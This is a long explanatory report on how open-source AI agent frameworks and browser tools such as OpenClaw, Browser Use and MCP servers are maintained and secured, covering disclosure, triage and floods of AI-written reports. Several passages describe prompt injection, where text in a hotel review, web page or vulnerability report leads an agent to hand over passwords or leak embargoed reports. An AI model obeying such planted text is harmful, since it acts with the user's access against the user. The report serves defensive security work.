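# Who maintains the security of open-source AI agent frameworks and browser tools

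## What the tools are and who is responsible for them

Open-source AI agent frameworks and browser tools are programs that let a language model do things on a computer instead of only producing text. An agent framework connects a model to tools, memory and other programs so that it can carry out tasks. A browser tool lets an AI agent open, read and act on web pages. The source code is public, and the licence allows anyone to use, copy and change it. Start-ups, foundations, large software firms, AI labs and volunteers publish this software. Its security depends on them reading reports of flaws, writing fixes, releasing new versions and warning people who run old ones.

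The best-known project of this kind is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Its code is hosted on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft. By 26 August 2026 the project had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks), 81,000 forks (copies) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Public interest has fallen considerably since March 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, but the project announced version 2.0 at the end of August, adding shared sessions and role-based permissions meant for companies.

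### One task, from request to browser

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a flight to Lisbon next Friday for under 200 euros and book it. The language model only produces text, so the framework has to carry out the search and the booking.

It begins by building a prompt around the request. A browsing agent's prompt usually sets out the agent's role, the current state of the page or session, what has happened so far and the actions available (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, 2025). OpenClaw also keeps memory between sessions in plain text files. One holds information about the user, another holds rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third holds notes on the tools it can use, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The user's home airport might come from the first of these files.

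Some of the available actions are part of the framework, and others come from MCP servers. These programs offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the connection works. The application that contains the model acts as a "host" and creates a separate client for each server it connects to. Client and server exchange protocol versions and capabilities, and then the client requests a list of the server's tools. The host merges all the lists into one registry. For the trip, a calendar server might offer a tool for reading appointments, and a browser server might offer tools for opening a page, clicking and typing.

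The model replies to the prompt with a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs, such as the calendar tool and next Friday's date. The framework passes this message to the server that provides the tool, which runs it and returns the result. The framework then puts the result into the next prompt. The server may be running on the user's machine or on somebody else's.

With the date settled, the agent uses a browser tool to make the booking on the airline's website. The tool can be a code library that developers build into an agent, like Browser Use, or an MCP server, like the one Microsoft publishes for Playwright, its software for controlling browsers. Either way, the tool has to turn the airline's page into something a model can process. Mudryi and colleagues found that tools mainly do this either by extracting the page's underlying structure of text, links and buttons,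 or by analysing an image of the page. The model returns an action, and the tool carries it out in the browser and sends the new state of the page back to the model. This repeats until the booking is complete.

The airline's site eventually requires a login. Mudryi and colleagues write that Browser Use introduced a way to keep the password from the company that runs the model. The user's machine holds a table that pairs each secret with a placeholder name. The prompt contains only the placeholder, and the framework swaps in the real value just before it types into the page. A model's output varies from run to run, so a placeholder can end up in the wrong field. The method also doesn't protect the open session that the browser holds after login, which works without a password.

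### Why a flaw here can do more harm

To book a flight, an agent uses a saved login and a payment card, may run commands on the user's computer, and reads several pages of text by people the user has never met. A small library that converts dates from one format to another can also have serious bugs, but it has no passwords, starts no programs and handles only what the surrounding application passes to it.

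The last of these makes prompt injection possible, in which a model wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as instructions. The model receives the user's request and the airline's page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words it should follow. A hotel review, for example, could contain a sentence addressed to AI agents. If the model follows it, the framework will act with the user's own access, and the action will look to the bank or airline as if the user took it.

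Mudryi and colleagues, who work at the security firm ARIMLABS and three Polish universities, tested this on Browser Use because it was open source and widely used. They showed that untrusted web content could take over an agent's behaviour and extract credentials, and that the check limiting which sites the agent could visit could fail. Two of the firm's consultants later wrote in TechRadar's *The security debt of browsing AI agents* that one element planted in an internal web page had caused a customer's agent to give away the credentials of the customer's technology chief during an authorised test attack. ARIMLABS sells security advice, so it has a commercial interest in telling this story. There is better evidence for the underlying flaw, which has a public record, and the consultants credit Browser Use with releasing a patch within days.

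The harm a flaw does depends heavily on what the user has connected to the agent. A flaw can do little damage on an isolated machine with no saved logins, but many agents have access to more than that. Guo and colleagues analysed 8,060 MCP servers in 2025 and found that 11.2% contained code that could call sensitive functions. Services that deal with authentication made up 43% of that group. The 11.2% figure measures what the code can reach, not whether anyone has misused it.

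### The terms of a security fix

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. For example, in March 2026 the OpenClaw project fixed a chat command that changed an access list without checking whether the user had administrator permission. Someone already logged in with lesser rights could therefore alter the list, without having to fool a language model. Agent software has many conventional flaws like this one alongside prompt injection, and changing the code fixes them.

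A maintainer is a person or organisation that can change a project's code and publish its releases. A contributor can propose a change, usually as a "pull request", but a maintainer has to accept it.

Someone who finds a security flaw should normally report it privately to the maintainers and publish it only once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called the embargo. Under GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022), the finder first reports the flaw through the project's security contact, and both sides publish the full details after the patch is out. According to GitHub's documentation, it is acceptable for the finder to go public if the maintainers do not respond or want too long a delay.

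Projects usually publish a flaw as a GitHub advisory, a notice whose identifier begins with GHSA. Other databases copy these notices. The database of GitHub's competitor GitLab, for example, lists the missing permission check as *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026), along with the version that fixes it. Many flaws also receive an identifier in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that people using different databases can be sure they mean the same flaw. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign a CVE ID. GitHub is a CNA, so a project that publishes there can request an ID without becoming a CNA itself. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds severity scores and product data to CVE records.

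A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. GitLab's record lists the permission flaw at 6.5, or "medium". Version 3.1 of the system calculates the score by adding an impact part and an exploitability part. The flaw exposed no secrets and did not interrupt the service, but it allowed serious unauthorised changes, which have a weight of 0.56. Multiplying that by a constant of 6.42 gives an impact of about 3.60. Exploitability is a constant of 8.22 multiplied by weights for an attack that works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), requires low privileges (0.62) and needs no action by a victim (0.85), which gives about 2.84. Before rounding, the two parts add up to about 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5. The score doesn't account for how many people run the software, or whether a particular user has linked the agent to a bank account.

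A dependency is a software package that another package needs in order to run. Agent frameworks have many dependencies, for chat apps, web connections and file formats, and a flaw in any of them can become a flaw in the framework. The framework's maintainers then have to adopt a fix that someone else wrote. Shared dependencies also spread risk between otherwise unrelated projects. For example, Guo and colleagues found that MCP servers written in Java rely overwhelmingly on a single family of packages, Spring.

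### How to find out who answers for a project

An outsider can learn a good deal from public pages, though the answer is seldom all in one place.

A repository's web address includes the name of the account that owns it, which belongs to a person or an organisation. This shows who controls the project on GitHub, but not who can release new versions to users. Most users install from package registries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, which have their own lists of accounts with publishing rights. A maintainer may be able to change the repository but not publish the package, or the reverse. OpenClaw's *Release policy* separates write access to the repository, approval of a release and deployment, so someone with broad rights over the code may still be unable to release it. If whoever is running a release lacks the right to approve it, the release waits for an eligible reviewer.

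A project's security contact is normally in a file named SECURITY.md or behind a button for private reports on its GitHub page. GitHub points out that without a contact, people who find a vulnerability do not know whom to write to. OpenClaw's incident plan lists private reports, GitHub advisories and automated scans among its sources of warnings, and provides for an "incident owner" to respond to each case. OpenClaw's maintainers discuss security issues in their own channel, according to the project's *Maintainer Handbook*.

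A legal entity may or may not be behind the accounts. The copyright line in the licence, the terms of service and the project's website may name one, and company or charity registers can confirm the details. Staff pages and the employers that maintainers list on their profiles can help show whether the entity employs anyone to work on the code.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a short and very common licence under which the authors provide the software "as is" and accept no liability for damage. Whoever owns the project, a user who has not paid or signed anything generally cannot demand a fix under such a licence, although legislation can give some kinds of owner duties that the licence does not mention.

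| Type of owner | Examples | Who decides on a fix | What an outsider should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-funded company | LangChain; Browser Use | The company's employees | Whether the free version gets fixes as promptly as the paid service |
| Project bought by a larger firm | Langflow (DataStax bought it in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in 2025); Flowise (Workday, 2025) | Employees of the buyer | Whether the security contact and publishing accounts moved with the sale |
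| Foundation | OpenClaw (OpenClaw Foundation, 2026); the MCP standard (Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, since December 2025) | The project's maintainers, some of whom other firms employ | Whether the foundation pays engineers or only provides a legal home |
| Large vendor | Playwright's MCP server (Microsoft) | The vendor's employees | Whether reports go to the project or to a company-wide security team |
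| Lone developer | Many small MCP servers | One person | The date of the last release, and whether anyone answers reports |

Browser Use is both a company and an open-source project. TechRadar reported that the company raised a $17 million seed round, its first large investment, led by the venture firm Felicis. The code had more than 60,000 stars on GitHub by May 2025. The investment pays for staff and an office that people who find vulnerabilities can write to. Investors also expect a return, and under that pressure the company has to choose between adding new features and the slower work of making old ones safe.

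The Agentic AI Foundation hosts the MCP standard and the official software for using it, but it is not responsible for the thousands of servers that other people have written to the standard, just as web standards bodies are not responsible for every website. Guo and colleagues gathered 17,630 entries from six online catalogues of MCP software. After they removed empty placeholders, inactive copies and similar entries, fewer than half remained as valid projects. Among the valid servers, 40.9% had received an update in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. An inactive server is not always abandoned, since a small program may be finished, and the figures do not separate lone developers from companies. Still, a user who finds a flaw in a server that has been inactive for more than a year has reason to doubt that it will be fixed.

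### OpenClaw's change of owner

These tools change owners, sometimes within months. Steinberger began OpenClaw as its only developer, and within a year it had a foundation behind it. On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would join the company and that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his website that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it. The foundation was still a plan at that point, and a group of volunteers continued to run the software for some time afterwards while its users multiplied, according to Osawa and Drew in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*.

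The foundation is now a tax-exempt US non-profit. OpenClaw's mid-2026 announcement of the foundation lists ten full-time staff, of whom six are engineers and four handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring. Vincent Koc was still chief architect in late November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). The foundation's stated purpose is to keep the project open, independent and under the MIT licence. The software company Red Hat, which already had a maintainer on the project, became a sponsor in September, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

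Steinberger's position makes it less clear that the foundation is a neutral owner. According to the announcement, he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", but he also works for OpenAI, where he leads a team improving OpenClaw. OpenAI is also a major donor to the foundation. These ties don't prove that OpenAI controls the project. The foundation has other large donors, and OpenAI has publicly committed to the project's independence. Still, the announcement's description of Steinberger's role is a better guide to who would settle a dispute over a security fix than the foundation's legal form is.

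### What "community-maintained" hides

People often describe projects like OpenClaw as community-maintained, which is fair judging by the volume of contributions. The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* cover 17,675 pull requests and commits. Koc told GitHub that some first-time contributors with no background in software had a specific problem, used an AI agent to write a change, and finished it with a maintainer's help.

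Far fewer people can act on those contributions. A maintainer activity report from OpenClaw (2026) for 23 May lists 45 people with access and profiles twelve of them in detail. Four of the twelve have a "release" tag: Steinberger, Koc, Patrick Erichsen and a maintainer who goes by Shadow. Two of these four also have an "admin" tag. Others among the 45 may have release rights that the report does not show, so at least four people could release code at that time, and the foundation has hired since. Thousands of people can write a fix for OpenClaw, but only a few dozen can review and accept one, and fewer can release it to users.

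The same report shows how unevenly the work is divided. Sixteen of the 45 were visibly active that day, and Steinberger accounted for 226 of the 894 recorded events on GitHub, about a quarter. A single Saturday is weak evidence of a project's normal habits, but it is a fair test of weekend coverage, which matters because attacks and serious security reports can come on any day.

The twelve profiles list the OpenClaw Foundation six times, Microsoft and Atlassian twice each, and OpenAI and Red Hat once each. All four people with the release tag are listed under the foundation. One of them is Steinberger, whom OpenAI had already hired by then, so a listed affiliation does not establish who pays a maintainer's salary. Employers matter because a company that lends an engineer to a project can also withdraw that engineer, and the contributor count would barely change.

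OpenClaw's handbook warns maintainers that the main line of development is not always the version in use, and tells them to tie urgent fixes to the branch that will ship. A user who sees a merged fix on GitHub may therefore still be running the flawed code, with no newer version to install.

Limiting release rights to a few people is still a sensible precaution, because an attacker could steal any account that can publish, and a malicious release of an agent framework would reach all the logins and machines its users have connected. The drawback is that everyone on a short list may be asleep, on holiday or in a new job when an urgent release is needed. A project can reduce this risk by having several approvers in different time zones and writing down who takes over in an emergency. OpenClaw keeps its emergency procedures in a private runbook for maintainers, which keeps useful information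 from attackers but also prevents users from seeing who would step in.

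## Receiving and checking vulnerability reports

The few people who can release a fix first have to learn about the flaw. Often an outsider finds it, and someone on the project then has to read the report, confirm the problem and decide how urgent it is. Security teams call this triage. Most triage happens in private, so it is harder to judge from outside than the code.

### From private message to confirmed flaw

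A project needs a reporting channel that anyone can find but only maintainers can read. This can be an email address or GitHub's private reporting feature, which maintainers have to opt in to. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub adds new security features*, only someone with admin permission on the repository can turn the feature on or off. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022), a new report appears in the project's list of advisories with the status "Needs triage" and becomes a draft advisory if the maintainers accept it. The reporter stays in the conversation and can help write the fix in a private copy of the code.

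Someone then has to acknowledge the report, so one person needs to be responsible for reading the channel each day. The reply can be two lines long, without assessing the report's merits. Reporters who know their message arrived have less reason to try more public routes.

Next, a maintainer tries to reproduce the flaw by making it happen on a known version of the software. *Security bugs*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), requires every report to give the exact versions affected, a description of the problem, and any settings or permissions on which it depends. The report must also include a reproducer, a script or set of steps that triggers the problem and confirms that it happened. Checking is still slow. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two foundations that support open-source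 projects, estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a single report.

Flaws are harder to reproduce when they involve a language model. Planted text that takes over an agent on one run may do nothing on the next, because the model's output varies. Maintainers would dismiss some real prompt injections if, after a single failed attempt, they applied the kernel developers' principle that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable. A usable report of a prompt injection includes the model, its settings, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded.

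The maintainer must also check whether someone has already reported the flaw, which requires a searchable record of open, closed and published reports. OpenClaw has written instructions for this stage that its maintainers can give to an AI assistant. The version in skills.sh's *Security Triage* allows a maintainer to close a report on four grounds: it duplicates a known advisory or fixed issue, it is wrong about how the released software behaves, it falls outside the project's security policy, or the project fixed the flaw before any affected release. The report stays open if the project has fixed the flaw in the main line of development but the latest release still has it.

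Maintainers prioritize reports by severity, but reporters' own ratings are unreliable. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how a given user has set up the software or what data is stored alongside it, and that some exaggerate. In a post about its security work, OpenClaw counted 109 reports marked "critical" by the end of April 2026. The maintainers had published 14 and closed the other 95 as invalid. Some of the rejected reports objected to the agent running commands, which is its intended function.

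Finally, the maintainer should tell the reporter when to expect the next message, which takes little more than a calendar entry. Otherwise, the reporter cannot tell whether the maintainer is working slowly on the report or neglecting it.

An outsider can check some of this without sending a report.

| Step | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Private channel | Private reporting is on in the exact repository concerned, and every link and address in SECURITY.md works |
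| Acknowledgement | The policy gives a response time, and timelines that reporters have published agree with it |
| Reproduction | The policy lists what a report must contain, and past advisories name exact affected versions |
| Duplicates | Some advisories credit more than one finder for the same flaw |
| Severity | Advisories show the full set of CVSS ratings behind a score, so that others can recalculate it |
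| Next reply | The policy promises updates at intervals, and published timelines have no long gaps |

Most of these checks cover only reports that the project accepted. A report that nobody answered usually leaves no public trace unless the reporter writes about it.

### The unanswered report to web-ui

Browser Use publishes a web application called web-ui alongside its main library, so that people can run its agents from a control page. Nils Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, found that an attacker could run code on the machine hosting web-ui. The application had no login, and a few dozen copies were open to the internet. *Getting RCE on browser-use/web-ui AI Agent Instances* (Amiet, 2025) gives the following chronology.

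| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the report | The link for reporting flaws in web-ui's SECURITY.md is broken, and private reporting appears to be off in that repository |
| 21 February | Amiet reports the flaw privately through the repository of the main Browser Use library, which belongs to the same organisation |
| 7 March | After two weeks without a reply, Amiet sends private messages to both founders on the social network X |
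| 14 March | Amiet adds a comment to the private report that tags both founders |
| 27 March | Another researcher opens a public issue in the web-ui repository, asking how to report a vulnerability |
| 29 March | A developer confirms in the public issue that the flaw is fixed, and releases version 1.7 the same day |
| 23 April | Amiet publishes the account, with the February report still unanswered |

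The fix came 36 days after the private report and two days after the public question. During those two days, anyone looking at the repository could learn that web-ui had an unpatched vulnerability. Amiet had avoided going public because a simple scanning tool could have located the flaw once someone knew to look.

This is the reporter's account, so it can't establish when the developers first read the report. They may have worked on the flaw for weeks without replying, but a reply would have told Amiet that work was under way. With a working link, the second researcher might have had no reason to ask in public. Amiet's chronology also doesn't mention a publication deadline. GitHub's guidance accepts publication when maintainers do not respond, so a deadline in the first message would have been reasonable and might have got more attention than the reminders did.

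The same organisation did better with the flaw that ARIMLABS found in its main library. A company's reputation is therefore a weak guide to how it handles reports about its smaller repositories, which may have different settings and nobody monitoring them. Maintainers can test their own process by asking someone outside the project to send a harmless report to each repository and timing the reply.

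### Reporting flaws to many small projects

It is harder to work out whom to contact about most MCP servers than at a company with two known founders. Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher, looked for MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet, tested them and reported what he found. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes four scans in July 2026 that drew on eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories. The scans confirmed 640 working servers, and he ran the full set of tests on 414 of them.

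The testing software gave each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually reviewed every finding that scored 70 or more. For the most serious ones, he also built a demonstration and ran it against the live server. This left 68 vulnerabilities to report. The automated results were much larger. The software flagged 38 servers for letting outsiders inject commands and 47 for problems with the tool descriptions that a model reads. Padilla warns that these counts are estimates because he has not yet measured the tests' accuracy against known cases.

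Padilla filed a GitHub advisory for each of the 68 vulnerabilities, with a 90-day embargo. When he wrote the study, 19 were public and 49 were still secret. He may have notified fewer than 68 maintainers, since one person can own several flawed servers and the study counts only advisories. He leaves the reply and repair rates until more of the embargoes have ended. The repair rate can't be inferred from the 19 public advisories, because he published them either after a maintainer acknowledged the flaw or after the embargo ran out. He describes three cases that ended in a fix, including one involving a document-search server that let outsiders alter its database queries.

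According to Padilla's preliminary remarks, some developers acknowledged and patched a flaw within 24 hours, while others did not respond for weeks. Some had abandoned repositories whose code was still running on public servers. Many had no SECURITY.md file or security contact. When private reporting was unavailable, Padilla posted a notice in the repository's issues, which are normally public. Such a notice has to get attention without revealing the flaw.

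Even a successful report can be hard to follow up. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A missing server may have been a short experiment, or it may have moved to a new address with the same flaw. An advisory also goes to the owner of the code, who may not be the person running it. The study covers only servers on the open internet and excludes programs that users run on their own machines, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. It therefore supports the conclusion that small maintainers respond very unevenly, but it gives no rate for MCP servers in general.

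### From worthless reports to too many good ones

Padilla checked his findings before sending them, but many people who look for flaws with AI do not, and maintainers were complaining about the resulting reports well before agent frameworks became popular. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation warned that people who handle incoming reports could burn out, according to heise online's *To the point of burnout*, and argued that projects should treat worthless AI-written reports as if the senders meant harm. Such reports cited real functions and sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use. In January 2026 the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for vulnerability reports because of them.

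The agent software OpenClaw let almost anyone set up an agent to search open-source projects for bugs and submit reports on its own, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now received hundreds at once. Many senders could not answer follow-up questions about the flaws they claimed to have found.

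OpenClaw reported that it received 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about twelve a day. The maintainers closed 746 (57%) as invalid and published 535. Ignoring the reports because most were invalid would have meant missing several hundred real flaws. Even at one hour each, the low end of the OpenSSF guide's estimate, reviewing them all would take about 82 hours a week, or two people working full time. Most of the maintainers have other jobs. Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had since dropped significantly as the software improved, so reports do not necessarily keep increasing at every project.

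Elsewhere the reports became more accurate and kept coming. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Robinson dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected users access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and OpenAI opened its own security programmes. The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70, counting enquiries as well as reports. The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to the maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Tarreau considered most of the new reports sound.

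Private reporting has grown in the same way across many more projects on GitHub. When GitHub opened the feature to everyone in 2023, about 180,000 repositories had enabled it and researchers had sent a little over 1,000 reports in total, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub introduces private vulnerability reporting for open source repositories*. By mid-2026, more than 1.7 million repositories had enabled it. Reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Evans (2026) wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that use of the channel was still at a record scale in late November. These totals combine good and bad reports, so they measure the load on maintainers, not the number of flaws.

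A valid report takes maintainers more work than a worthless one. They can close a report of an invented flaw once they fail to reproduce it, but a real flaw needs a fix, a release and a notice to users. Better AI tools for finding flaws therefore give maintainers more work, even though the reports become less annoying.

#### The same flaw, many times

Many of the valid reports are also duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools (reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). On a private list, reporters cannot see what others have already sent. Maintainers spent their time pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

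The kernel developers responded by giving up some secrecy. The Linux kernel documentation requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same bug at around the same time, often on the same day. The reporter describes the problem publicly but holds back the reproducer, which maintainers can request privately. The reasoning is that an attacker with the same tool can probably find the same bug, so an embargo protects users less than it used to and prevents reporters from noticing duplicates.

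Agent projects have reasons to be more cautious than the kernel. A public description of a flaw narrows an attacker's search, and someone running an agent on a home computer may take weeks to install an update while their email and payment accounts stay connected. The kernel's approach makes most sense for a flaw that several people have already reported independently. For a single report, a private channel with a quick search for duplicates is safer, provided that somebody reads the reports.

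### Checking reports before maintainers see them

GitHub and Microsoft tried a different approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which their own staff did the checking. AI produced thousands of raw findings, which the two companies reduced to 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). MDASH is also the name of a Microsoft tool that uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them, according to *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

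A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how Microsoft and GitHub checked vulnerabilities in six open-source projects. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. Two of the projects are for AI agents: AutoGPT, an agent framework, and FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers. The others, Caddy, Express, ImageMagick and Netty, handle web traffic, images and network connections.

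By 15 November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws. Of these fixes, 14 were in an official release and 41 were not yet released. The remaining 44 flaws had no completed fix. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with a checked fix made the work much faster.

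The checking still took time, but Microsoft paid for it. On average, the researchers spent about two days on each project, and each project received 16 or 17 reports. That is about one hour per report if one person did the work, and about seven hours if all seven researchers did, which is close to the OpenSSF guide's range for a maintainer working alone. Volunteer projects gain a great deal when a large company pays for those hours, but the method will spread only as far as companies are willing to pay for it.

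The results are encouraging but don't prove that checked reports get fixed sooner. The pilot had no comparison group of similar projects that received raw findings. All six projects had received support from GitHub's security fund, so their maintainers may have been better prepared than most. Microsoft also announced a new version of its security model at the same time, which gives it a commercial reason to present the pilot well. The companies removed duplicates as well as mistakes, so the drop from thousands of findings to 99 doesn't measure the error rate.

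### What to ask of reporters

Most projects do not have seven researchers to check vulnerability reports. They can ask more of the people who send reports, accept fewer reports, or use AI to sort them.

Requiring a working reproduction is the best of these rules for most projects. It makes the reporter do the first hours of checking and screens out untested reports. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's guidance *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) says that maintainers will give low priority to reports without one. It also warns that an AI model may refuse to write an attack, in which case the reporter has to write it by hand. Some honest reporters will lack the skill, so a project should move their reports down the queue rather than delete them. A reproduction can also help an attacker, which is another reason to have a private reporting channel that works.

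Reproducing the reported behavior is less conclusive for an agent framework than for most software. A reporter can easily and reliably show an agent running a command, but the report must also show that someone gained access the project meant to deny them. CNCF therefore recommends giving scanning tools the project's threat model, which states the attacks the project tries to prevent, before they file reports.

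A project can also require reporters to include a patch. Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that fixes matter more than findings, and that even a rejected patch can save maintainers hours by showing them where the problem lies. Torvalds likewise told people who find bugs with AI to write a patch. But someone who understands an attack may not understand the framework well enough to fix the flaw, and a plausible patch can hide a symptom without removing the cause. Maintainers still have to review each patch, and OpenClaw's already have thousands of proposed changes to read. The Linux kernel documentation's general rules for reports sensibly require a reproducer but describe a tested fix as only "highly desirable".

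Limiting who can report vulnerabilities made more sense during the period of worthless reports than it does now. Larson suggested using puzzles to block automated senders, capping the number of reports, and having platforms restrict newly registered users, according to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*. Pi, the agent framework on which OpenClaw is built, has tried something similar for ordinary issues and code changes. Its maintainers were receiving 30 to 50 AI-written issues a day and began automatically closing submissions from anyone who had not already proved useful, according to the newsletter MyClaw.

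This rule is risky for security reports because a stranger with a new account may have found a serious flaw. A cap is also risky when most reports are valid, because the flaws reported above the limit remain in the software. Reputation is also easy to fake. OpenClaw's Vincent Koc told GitHub that the maintainers had been treating badges for accepted work as a sign of trust, and that people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect them. It is safer to judge how a sender behaves after the first message. The kernel team may abandon a report if the sender does not answer promptly or cannot discuss the finding.

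AI can do much of the sorting by comparing a new report with hundreds of old ones, checking whether the functions it mentions exist, and running the reproduction on a clean machine. The maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland has an agent examine incoming reports and repeatedly challenges its conclusions, until the agent either produces a long rebuttal for the sender's AI or shows that the flaw is real. The maintainer regrets having accepted false reports in the past and now prefers to push back too hard. That preference is risky, because a model that has learned to argue against reports may also lead a tired maintainer to dismiss a real one. OpenClaw's short list of grounds for closing a report is a useful safeguard, because a person can check each ground against the evidence.

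An AI agent that reads vulnerability reports is open to prompt injection. A sender could include a sentence telling the agent to mark the report as urgent or to reveal other reports still under embargo. The agent should therefore not be able to close or publish anything, and it should reproduce reported vulnerabilities on a machine without passwords or access to the rest of the private queue.

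## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

After reproducing a report, a maintainer still has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. A vulnerability normally gets a private fix, a published advisory and a CVE ID, so users hear about it. The maintainer closes any other report or adds it to the ordinary list of bugs and feature requests. For agent frameworks, the hardest decisions are about prompt injection.

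### The test a maintainer applies

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". In practice, a maintainer has to ask whether the behaviour crossed a security boundary the project promised to keep, who crossed it, and whether changing the project's code can fix it.

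A security boundary separates what a person or program may do from what it may not. A project may promise to enforce this boundary in its documentation or imply that promise through a feature. A setting called "allowed domains", for instance, implies that the agent will stay on those domains. Under the CVE rules, behaviour with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability, and neither should a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings. Insecure default settings should count. Getting past a detection tool normally should not, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern.

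Whether an action counts as a vulnerability can depend on who is able to perform it. OpenClaw's chat command for changing the access list was vulnerable because someone without administrator rights could use it, whereas an administrator changing the list would have been normal use.

Maintainers can repair only their own code. If the fault is in a dependency, the CVE ID belongs to the dependency, and updating to the fixed version does not mean the project has a new vulnerability of its own. But a flaw still counts if nobody can repair it yet, and under the rules numbering authorities should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists. Whether a project can repair a flaw helps to show who has to act, but it is a poor guide to how much danger users are in. Maintainers can easily forget this when they close a report with the comment that the model is to blame.

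### Why agents strain the test

A maintainer can usually trace a conventional flaw to faulty code, such as a missing permission check. But an attacker can steal a password from an agent even when all the code works as written. Suppose a hotel review contains instructions for the flight-booking agent to visit another site and enter the airline password there. The browser tool reads the review correctly, and the framework adds it to the prompt, as it does with every page. The model then outputs a valid request to open the other site and type the password, and the browser tool carries it out.

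It is also hard to say who crossed a boundary. The person who wrote the review never logged in to anything, so a maintainer who looks only at the login will see an authorised user doing something permitted. The project has to decide whether the model counts as part of the user, in which case there was no intruder, or as a separate party that strangers can influence.

### Two flaws in Browser Use

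Mudryi and colleagues used white-box analysis, which examines source code as well as behaviour, to study Browser Use. They reported two serious flaws in 2025.

| | Bypass of the allowed-domains check | Theft of credentials through prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The code misread some web addresses | The model obeyed text on a web page |
| Consequence | The agent could visit sites that the user had not allowed | The agent could send the user's login details to a stranger |
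| CVSS score | 9.3 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |
| CVE ID in the study | CVE-2025-47241 | None listed |
| Fix in the study | Version 0.1.45 | None described |

Before the agent opens a page, the allowed-domains check compares the page's address with a list the user supplied. For addresses in one unusual but valid form, the code read the wrong part as the site's name. The check could therefore approve an address that took the browser somewhere not on the list, including to services inside the user's own network.

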